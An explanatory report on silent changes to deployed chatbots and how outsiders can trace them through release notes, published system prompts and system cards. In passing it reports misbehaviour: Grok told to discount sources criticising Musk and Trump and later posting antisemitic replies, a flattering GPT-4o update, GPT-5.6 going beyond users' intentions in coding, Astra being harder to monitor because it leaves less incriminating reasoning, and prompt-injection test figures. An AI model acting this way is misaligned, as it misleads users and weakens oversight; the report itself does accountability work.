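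A dialog box in Claude Code explained the cut in reasoning effort. When users still complained, Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. The company eventually reversed the change. Notices inside a product can tell its users about a change, but a researcher reviewing their results a year later can't consult them.

Anthropic stated in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately lowered the default after its own tests showed "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". The statement is defensible if "models" means the weights and the range of settings they support, but Anthropic's decision still made the work worse for users who kept the default.

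The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the relevant surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

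Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the word limit. Anthropic discovered its effect only when it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A diff of the prompt would have revealed the new line on April 16, but not its effect on coding. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 that day, so the new model was an obvious but possibly wrong explanation for any difference users noticed.

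Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It said users had made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending reports through the product or posting reproducible examples online. None of the three changes affected the API, so a public record that tested Claude only through the API would not have shown them.

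### Grok's instructions

Unlike ChatGPT and Claude, Grok gives many of its answers publicly, in replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its thinking. Its responses revealed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an xAI engineer blamed an employee for the change and said that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

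On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users spotted the problem, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. According to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change occurred at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14.

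In the same month, Grok also expressed skepticism about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

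That publication allowed journalists to report a change almost immediately. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions for Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Verge reported the edit on July 7, and *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered it in Fortune the next morning. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that day.

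xAI later blamed a change other than the published edit, which had looked like the obvious cause. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added a set of old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to answer hateful posts with hateful replies. xAI said it found the harmful lines through experiments.

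If xAI is right, the public history of Grok's prompt included a change from the right weekend, but not the one that caused the worst posts. Outsiders cannot easily rule out that both changes contributed, because the old and new instructions pushed Grok in a similar direction. In its account, xAI names the instructions it blames but gives no test results separating their effects from those of the published edit.

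Tests by the New York Times, described by The Decoder, suggest that xAI's edits that summer had a wider effect. By July 11, updates to Grok had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The shift was largest on government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. After the July edit, Grok also claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By repeating its questions, the Times could detect changes in ordinary political answers that were far less conspicuous than praise for Hitler.

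### A change that Anthropic denied

User complaints do not always lead to a confirmed change. In August 2024, some users thought that Claude had become less helpful. Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had made "no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline" (the system that runs the model) (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The complaints may have been due to chance, because a model's answers vary and a few bad ones in a row can look like a decline. But Anthropic's denial did not mention the chat app's system prompt or safety classifiers. The absence of widespread issues also doesn't rule out a fault like the one in August 2025, which for weeks affected fewer than one in a hundred requests to one model. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API and inference layer were working properly,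 but users were still right that something had changed.

The 2024 complaints remain unproven. Dated answers to the same questions from before and during that August could have supported either Anthropic or its critics.

Users can also be right about a decline but wrong about the cause. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The decline was real, but Anthropic attributed it to bugs. A surge in complaints is therefore better evidence that something changed than of what changed or why.

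### Who noticed first

The time from a change to the company's public explanation ranged from about a day to five weeks:

| Change | First known sign of trouble | Time to a public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Expert testers' doubts before release, then usage data and user feedback | 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users | About 1 day |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Less than a week |
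| Grok, July 2025 | Offensive public posts, which xAI said it noticed the next morning | 4 days |
| Claude routing fault, August 2025 | User complaints | 35 days |
| GPT-5.2 Extended setting, January 2026 | Not disclosed | 25 days |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | User complaints | 28 days |

The o4-mini case is the only clear one in which automated monitoring caught the problem first. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's staff had a warning before the release but lacked a test that could confirm it. Anthropic's tests missed both the server faults and the Claude Code bug, so the company relied on user reports to learn that something was wrong.

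Companies tended to explain the most conspicuous failures fastest. If a chatbot on X answers a question about baseball by talking about genocide, that one reply shows that something is wrong, and thousands of people can see it. When a chatbot spends less time reasoning, no single answer makes the change obvious, and each user of a private chatbot sees only their own conversations.

Some faults went undetected for a time by both users and monitoring. Claude's routing fault had been present for more than three weeks when complaints jumped on August 29. An unrelated change that day to how Anthropic distributed requests had made the fault far more common. Without that change, the fault might have continued at 0.8% for much longer, and the few people it affected might have put their bad answers down to chance.

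## What do release notes, published prompts and specifications now disclose?

People who suspect that a chatbot has changed can check its provider's published records as well as other users' complaints. OpenAI publishes dated release notes and a behavior specification, the Model Spec. Anthropic publishes the core of the standing instructions Claude receives in its chat apps. These records cover far more changes than the companies' explanations of particular failures do, but they rarely show how much the answers changed.

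### OpenAI's release notes, entry by entry

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* begin in July 2024 and have 38 entries from June 2025 to November 24, 2026. This count uses OpenAI's own page up to August 18, 2026, and then Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy kept by a website that collects software companies' announcements.

Eighteen of the entries announce launches, usually of models. Six announce retirements, five announce changes to the Model Spec, and nine describe updates to something people were already using. A few could go in more than one group. For example, OpenAI titled its March 3, 2026 entry "GPT-5.3 Instant Update", but no earlier entry introduces GPT-5.3 Instant, so it belongs with the launches.

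The nine updates are the entries most relevant to silent change, because users kept the same name while the service behind it changed:

| Update | What OpenAI reported | Known limitations |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, June 6, 2025 | Withdrawn after a rise in content flags | Only the reason for the withdrawal |
| Advanced Voice, June 7, 2025 | More natural speech, better translation | Uneven audio quality and rare unintended sounds |
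| GPT-5 Instant, October 3, 2025 | Better responses to people in distress | None |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, January 22, 2026 | More conversational | None |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, February 4, 2026 | Changes to thinking time | Only an error it had already fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, February 10, 2026 | More measured tone, clearer advice | None |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 16, 2026 | Fewer teaser phrases | None |
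| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 28, 2026 | Easier to read, fewer long or bullet-heavy replies | Only the loss of an editing feature |
| GPT-6, October 29, 2026 | More concise, less flattering | None |

None of the nine entries gives a figure for the size of the change or identifies a dated snapshot. Several refer to monitoring or tests, but OpenAI published no numbers from these checks. Its monitoring had counted more content flags for o4-mini. In October 2025, the company wrote that GPT-5 Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on questions from people in distress. It also based one cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time on testing.

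When release notes give no numbers, it can be hard to tell even which way a model has changed. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22, 2026, then more "measured and grounded in tone" on February 10. The second update may have partly reversed the first or addressed a different problem. Readers can't tell from the notes whether to expect a difference in tone between answers from early January and late February.

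Launches sometimes get more detail than updates. OpenAI included charts of human preferences and test results for o3-pro in June 2025, and reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was about 25% faster. It was also more specific about some earlier updates, such as in January 2025, when it named five benchmarks on which GPT-4o had improved, without giving the scores. It named no benchmarks for any of the nine later updates.

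### The promise of May 2025

In a post after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update. Elsewhere in the post, it made a weaker commitment to "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT.

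Outsiders can't fully test the first promise, because changes that OpenAI never announced have no entry. OpenAI broke the promise at least twice, disclosing the o4-mini snapshot of June 2025 and the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time only afterward.

The promise about limitations is easier to check. Among the nine updates, only the Advanced Voice entry, published five weeks after the promise, has a section on known limitations. It lists unexpected variations in tone and pitch, and rare sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The seven updates since then have no similar section. In May 2026 OpenAI told users that GPT-5.5 Instant would lose canvas, a feature for editing text and code, but the loss of that feature does not show whether the model's answers had new weaknesses.

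OpenAI sometimes discloses a limitation outside its release notes. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The July 2026 release note about GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this. Readers who know about system cards can find the warning, but OpenAI has described the cards as documents for big launches, so small updates may not get one.

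In August 2024, OpenAI explained why its release notes were vague. It introduced a GPT-4o update with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then added that users tended to prefer the new version. It said it would like to describe exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was "an ongoing area of research in itself". In March 2026, it still described tone and conversational flow as problems that benchmarks don't always capture.

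This explanation is partly right. OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them in one update, so even its own staff may struggle to list every effect. But it could still measure some of them. For example, it could have counted how often phrases such as "You'll never believe…" appeared before and after the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI also said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. If it did, it probably had figures on flattery when it updated GPT-6 in October 2026, but it published none in the release note.

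### Changes scattered across several lists

The *Model Release Notes* also omit some of the largest changes to ChatGPT. Three entries describe changes to GPT-5.2 in early 2026, but none announces the model's arrival or its retirement from ChatGPT. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the app, includes a June 12 release note announcing the model's retirement and the transfer of existing conversations to the matching version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in early May, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), but the first entry about it in the *Model Release Notes* is for the May 28 update.

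This list omits another important change. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, and announced the update in a blog post, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The post is more informative than any of the nine updates in the release notes. It reports that in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

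That figure compares Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, which is useful to paying users whose quick replies used to come from that model and now come from Sol. It doesn't show people who were already using Sol how much it had changed since its July version.

The post also includes both models' answers to a user who asked whether they could cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer covered rain, wind, temperature, coastal mist and a beach hazard warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was that the rider would probably stay dry and that the headwind was the bigger problem. OpenAI published this pair to illustrate an improvement, so it is little evidence of how the two models usually differ. A public record of changed answers would need many such pairs.

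After the update, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two versions. OpenAI had changed the version in ordinary chats but not the one in Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming.

Free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna that month. OpenAI presented this as wider access, while The Decoder described it as more chats but a weaker model. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's figures, in which Luna's replies contained errors less often than GPT-5.5 Instant's but more often than Sol's. To judge whether an update was an improvement, someone reading a list of changes may therefore need to know what a user had before and what other users received.

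The separate release notes for the ChatGPT app list some of the missing changes among many others. OpenAI posted 40 different entries there between September 22 and October 30, 2026. Six introduced or updated a model, and the rest covered topics such as flashcards, Vietnamese payment methods and virtual clothing try-ons.

Only one of those six, the launch of GPT-6.1 Terra, also appears in Releasebot's copy of the *Model Release Notes*. The missing five include the October 7 arrival of GPT-6 in ordinary chats for both free and paying users. Conversely, the *Model Release Notes* list the October 29 update that made GPT-6 less flattering, but the app's notes had no entry for it the next day.

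For developers, OpenAI also lists API changes in a changelog and upcoming API retirements on a separate page. A company-wide list, titled *Mga note ng pag-release* in Filipino, covers both the app and the API. In November 2026 the list included a new way to pay for purchases, a tool for changing employees' email addresses and the planned retirement of two older voice modes.

OpenAI can also edit these lists after publication. Between June and August 2026, it made small, harmless corrections to two old entries in the *Model Release Notes* without marking the changes. One correction removed a stray comma from the o4-mini notice. A more important edit could be just as hard to notice without an older copy.

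Outside copies of release notes help, but they can be ambiguous. Releasebot has two differently worded entries for the release of GPT-6.2 in the API, dated November 17 and November 18, 2026. It found the November 18 entry first. OpenAI may have rewritten and re-dated the entry, or it may have posted both.

Releasebot found an entry dated November 24 that same day, but didn't find one dated November 23 until December 3. The November 23 entry announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would be removed from ordinary chats on December 23. Users had 30 days' notice if OpenAI published the entry on its stated date, but only about 20 if OpenAI added it just before Releasebot found it. A history of changes therefore needs to record when each notice became public as well as its stated date.

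### What changes to the Model Spec show

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a catalog entry for the October 2025 version, records that OpenAI gives versions their own dated web addresses and has dedicated the text to the public domain. OpenAI also keeps a public changelog. Anyone can save two versions, compare them word by word and publish the result, so the Model Spec is much closer to Wikipedia's system than the release notes are.

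The specification has changed substantially. In September 2025 OpenAI revised the order of authority for conflicting instructions. Its top-level rules had previously had the same authority as system messages. OpenAI renamed that level "Root" and placed it above system messages, which made clear which rules no instruction in a conversation can override. In October it expanded the guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

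Edits to OpenAI's Model Spec are public commitments that people can hold the company to, but a diff doesn't show whether a model follows them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, so reading it would not have warned users. OpenAI acknowledged afterward that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests, and that it was still working on areas its tests did not cover. It had earlier published some early results on how well models followed the specification with *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Regular results for each model and each version of the text would make later diffs much more useful. Diffs of Anthropic's constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec, also don't show whether a model follows the text.

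The specification's dates don't reliably show when behavior changed either. OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognize distress on October 3, 2025, more than three weeks before it added the new guidance on delusions and mania to the specification. In August 2026 it announced that it had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers, and 12 days later it clarified the specification's guidance on teenagers' relationships with chatbots. Researchers who used these dates to divide their data into "before" and "after" could put some of the new behavior in the "before" group.

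The latest revision of the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, makes it less useful for following changes in style. OpenAI reorganized it around five values and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The same day, the company made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for some users. OpenAI can now make many such changes without editing the specification.

### Anthropic's archive of system prompts

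Anthropic publishes the system prompts Claude receives on its website and mobile apps, which are better evidence of what changed than a general description. The archive goes back to July 2024, when Claude 3 was current. Anthropic dates each prompt and keeps old versions online. It used to put them all on one page but now has an index and a separate page for each model. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from October 15, 2025 and a revision from January 18, 2026.

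The pages are also available as plain text, so a program can compare them easily. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a public repository built to make these comparisons. It uses Git, software that records successive versions of files and can show the differences between them. Willison made a simpler version in April 2026 and had Claude Fable 5.1 build the new one in September.

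The repository organizes the prompts in two ways. One set of files follows each model family, such as Opus or Haiku, and shows what changed from one model to the next. The other follows each specific model and shows the edits Anthropic made without releasing a new version, such as the two edits to Opus 4's prompt. The second set is more useful for tracking silent updates, because different models also differ in their training.

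A program checks Anthropic's pages once a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then summarizes each change, and readers can subscribe to the summaries. Willison did not want Claude to write them because the instructions in its own prompt might influence how it described those instructions.

Willison created the repository's older entries retroactively and gave them the dates on Anthropic's pages, so they can't confirm when a prompt went into service. For changes since September 2026, the daily checks provide an outside record of when the text appeared online, but they can't show when Anthropic started using it.

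### Two changes to Claude's prompts

Two comparisons by Willison show how much a prompt diff can reveal. One covers the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the other covers the change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 about four months later:

| Models | Subject | Older prompt | Newer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | US president | Stated that Donald Trump was president | No such statement |
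| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Disordered eating | Not mentioned by name | No precise diet or exercise guidance if a user shows signs of it |
| Fable 5 to 5.1 | Song lyrics | No detailed section | No lyrics, even in part, unless published before 1929 |
| Fable 5 to 5.1 | Illegal drugs | Other rules on illegal substances | No specific dosing advice, but life-saving information allowed |
| Fable 5 to 5.1 | Abusive users | One warning, after which Claude could end the chat | Stay steady and helpful, with no mention of ending the chat |

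A deleted instruction doesn't always mean a changed answer, as the line about the president shows. Newer training data had apparently made the line unnecessary for Opus 4.7, so it should name the same president as the earlier model, whose prompt included the line.

Anthropic also uses prompts to correct a model's habits. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, it told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped this rule for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumes this was because the new model no longer overused those words. A similar rule then appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have been correcting different models to get the same result, though someone reading only the diffs might think it kept changing its mind about style.

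The rule on disordered eating is more likely to change answers. Once a user shows signs of it, Claude should give no "specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans" on diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, even to help set healthier goals. Someone who mentions skipping meals and later asks for a daily calorie target should not get a number. But Opus 4.6 may already have learned in training not to give one. The diff can't show whether it had, and finding out would require asking both models the same questions.

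Fable 5.1's prompt has a long new section on lyrics. Claude should refuse to reproduce even a chorus or a last line, and after refusing, it should also turn down reworded requests in the same conversation. It can reproduce songs and poems first published before 1929, but should rely on its own knowledge of the date, not on what the user says. Willison suspected a connection with Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell's lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, which had been reported a few days earlier. The timing fits, but a diff shows only the new wording, so the reason for the change is still a guess.

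Willison's test of a related rule suggests that the prompt shapes replies. The new section also bars Claude from drawing known characters, and gives the example of a parent asking for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request, it recognized Sonic, declined to draw him and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, almost exactly as in the example. Because the request matched the example word for word, the test doesn't show how consistently Claude applies the rule to other requests. It also doesn't show what Fable 5 would have drawn.

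Under the new paragraph on drugs, Claude should refuse to give specific advice on doses, timing or combinations of illegal substances. It should still explain dangerous interactions, signs of an overdose and when to get help. It can also refer people to DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki for harm-reduction information. Willison ran a program over the earlier prompts and found no links to websites other than Anthropic's. Readers can now see which organizations Anthropic recommends, and will be able to see if it replaces them.

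An automatic summary can also help readers notice deleted rules, which are easy to miss when looking only for new text. A summary generated by GPT-5.6 Luna reported that Anthropic had removed several instructions meant to discourage dependence on Claude, including one against inviting users to keep talking. As with the line about the president, the removal doesn't establish that Claude's behavior changed.

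### Instructions missing from the archive

The prompt Anthropic publishes for Claude omits the tool descriptions Claude also receives, which explain what each tool does and how to use it. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got 23 names, including tools for searching the web, finding places and looking up past conversations. Willison believed the list was the same as for Opus 4.6 but had no public record to check it against.

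Anthropic also omits blocks of instructions that it adds when particular features are on, so a diff of the published prompts can mislead. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer contained the instruction that let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user, but Claude could still describe detailed rules when Willison asked. Claude said it would try several times to redirect the person, give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued.

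Claude's reply attributed these rules to a separate block and listed similar blocks for memory, web search, citations and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, so the reply is less reliable than a published text, but it is plausible because it included specific rules for a feature that the public prompt no longer mentioned. Anthropic may have moved the instruction to an unpublished block when deleting it from the public prompt, or the unpublished block may have existed all along.

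The missing blocks also matter for factual answers. Anthropic could change its instructions on when Claude searches the web, or how it cites sources, without changing the public prompt.

Anthropic's archive doesn't include the system prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tool for office tasks. It therefore didn't show the word limit that made Claude Code worse at programming in April 2026, even though that limit was a system prompt change.

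### What other providers publish

In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chatbots. By that account, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek did not publish theirs. The statement omits xAI, which started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025. Willison didn't say whether he left it out because its published prompts were out of date or because he didn't consider it a major lab.

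OpenAI announces some prompt changes without publishing the old or new wording. In May 2025 it reported that it had edited GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would use its image generator when asked for a picture. In January 2026 it reported an edit that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users learn what OpenAI wanted to achieve but can't check what else it changed. Anthropic's archive lets users check the wording of the published part of a prompt, but they often have to work out its purpose themselves.

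Google and DeepSeek have documented some changes to the models behind their API names. For example, Google documented that it had redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash. Developers can learn about a new model from these notices, but not about edits to a chatbot's instructions.

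## Can a published safety test be tied to the model being served?

OpenAI's recent release notes give no figures on how much its updates changed a model's behavior, but AI companies do publish figures from their safety tests in system cards, also called model cards, which usually come out with a new model. Regulators, researchers and businesses use these results as evidence about how a model behaves. But the results apply to today's chatbot only if it runs the version the company tested, and outsiders have few ways to check that.

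### How cards compare a model with its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect a model, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and Sol resisted 96.23%. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

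OpenAI warns in the card that figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The name GPT-5.6 Sol had referred to two versions since August 6, so the name alone doesn't identify which one OpenAI compared with Astra. OpenAI adds that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards, because its tests and grading methods change. Readers therefore can't measure the effect of the August update by subtracting GPT-5.6's scores in its own card from its scores in Astra's.

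OpenAI ran several of the tests on the model without classifiers and other outside safeguards, to check that the model behaved safely by itself. ChatGPT users get the model with those safeguards, so they may see more refusals than you would expect from the scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, the general-use configuration, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The two can therefore respond differently to the same request.

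Anthropic sometimes infers one configuration's results from the other's. Before launching the previous pair in June 2026, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, such as deception, and found a low level, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same. This inference is sensible for tendencies that come from the weights, but weaker for behavior that depends on the safeguards.

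Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and revised it two days later because the original described an earlier version of the safeguards on developing advanced language models. Anthropic noted in the revised card that a safeguard could pass a request to an Opus model. Some people using Fable 5 could then have received answers from a model that Fable 5's test results don't describe.

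Anthropic's cards also give figures for earlier models. According to a blog post by the company Digital Applied (2026), the Fable 5 card puts the success rate of prompt injection in coding tasks at 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Abraham and Bucknall report that Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier 2026 model, similarly gives changes in refusal rates and safety scores since Gemini 3 Pro.

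All these comparisons are between models with different names. People can use them to learn what to expect when they move to a new model, but the comparisons usually miss changes made to a model between launches while its name stays the same.

### Cards for updates

OpenAI has made exceptions for at least two updates. The first, on October 3, 2025, trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. The release note gave no figures, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

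The addendum came out on October 27, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the update. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, it compares the October 3 version with one from August 15. OpenAI published the original GPT-5 card on August 7, so the August 15 version may not be the one OpenAI tested for the launch.

The update also led OpenAI to test later models more widely. In its GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI said it had added tests on mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks. It can now report on these topics with each model launch.

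The second exception is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update, with sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and obeying restrictions. OpenAI published it on October 7, the same day that GPT-6 arrived in ordinary chats and the chat-latest alias moved to a new snapshot, so users and researchers did not have to wait three weeks for it as they had before.

Finding the right card can still take some work. OpenAI first covered GPT-6 Sol in an appendix added to the Astra card on September 22. The October card came next, followed on November 17 by OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next versions of both Sol and Astra, so readers also have to check which model a result refers to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI systems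 and placed Sol below that level.

OpenAI can also revise a card when the model hasn't changed. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. Anyone comparing the September 3 scores with the corrected ones could mistake the correction for a change in Astra's behavior. OpenAI listed the correction in a dated change log at the top of the card, which makes this misreading easier to avoid.

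### One model with several sets of safeguards

Even a precise name for the weights may not identify which system someone tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an outside assessment of how much the model could help someone misuse biology. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants with the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, but different safeguards.

One test used requests for help with evading screening. An early variant with its biological classifiers turned off rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with all the safeguards intended for the public refused throughout. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses" would therefore have been true of only some of the variants in early testing.

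SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public launch. Its account is useful because it describes the safeguards in place for each result. Someone repeating the test a year later would need to know whether OpenAI had changed those safeguards.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall studied how well outsiders can connect tests like these to the models in service. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about nine companies that offer their own models through an API, and four more for seven services that host models from several developers.

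The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These totals are a poor guide to whether a company's safety tests can be traced to particular model versions, because only 7 points cover that link, while 12 cover the retirement of old models.

The answers to individual questions are more informative:

- Eight of the nine companies keep release notes or a changelog. The paper gives the number that document behavior changes in individual versions as both four and three, and only two flag changes relevant to safety.
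- Five document a way for developers to request a fixed version. Two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.
- Of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.
- Seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare those results between versions.
- None gives outsiders a way to match an API response to the published test of the version that produced it.

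One person scored the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the companies, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documents for a counterexample before accepting each zero. They recorded the evidence for every score, with a quotation and the date they saw it.

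Anthropic came closest to tying its published tests to the model being served. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had tested the final released snapshot, which developers can request by name. But some of the figures on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to estimate risk, but the resulting figure doesn't describe the version people use.

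### Tracing GPT-5's test results

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example because OpenAI documented it in unusual detail. An outside auditor who wanted to connect its safety results to the model in service would run into trouble at each step:

1. The auditor starts with the test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives safety scores by category for several models, including gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking.
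2. The auditor looks for the versions that OpenAI tested. Those two names refer to product lines, and OpenAI can change the models behind them. The API offers the dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced the scores. The card has the same date, so this snapshot is a reasonable guess for one of the two models, but it is still a guess.
3. The auditor sends questions to that snapshot. The API returns a model name with each response, but the auditor has to take OpenAI's word for it. No public mechanism confirms that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the test.
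4. The auditor looks for the rules that applied during the test. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, not particular snapshots, so the auditor can't tell which revision governed the tested version.
5. The auditor turns to ChatGPT, where OpenAI doesn't disclose which snapshot is answering. OpenAI also keeps training ChatGPT's router on data such as when users switch models, so the proportion of questions each model answers could change even if the models stayed the same.

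The third step is also a problem in practice. Facchini's investment test gave different results a year apart for what was supposedly the same GPT-4.1 snapshot, and nobody outside OpenAI could establish why. Rerunning the safety tests would help, but some companies' terms restrict benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that companies could link a safety test to the model being served, because one hosting service already does part of this. Replicate labels each deployed version with a hash, a short code that is computed from the version's contents and changes if they change. An auditor can record the hash during a test and later request the same version.

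A hash would settle the second step for GPT-5 if OpenAI published one in the card and offered that version through the API. It would help less with the third, because outsiders can't compute the hash of a model whose weights are secret and would have to trust OpenAI to report the right one. The hash would also need to cover the system prompt and classifiers, since either can change an answer.

### The same name for different models

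A test result is even harder to trace if it names only an alias. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months so that developers' existing software would still work. When it released DeepSeek-V2.5, it switched both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder, which had referred to different models, to the new model.

DeepSeek recorded these releases in its public notes, so readers can match a dated test result to the release it probably describes. Without a date, a safety score for "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of them.

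The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not. A business that uses GPT-5 through Azure may therefore see refusals that don't appear in tests of OpenAI's API.

The hosts can also run the same model at different numerical precisions, which may affect its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model. It runs OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

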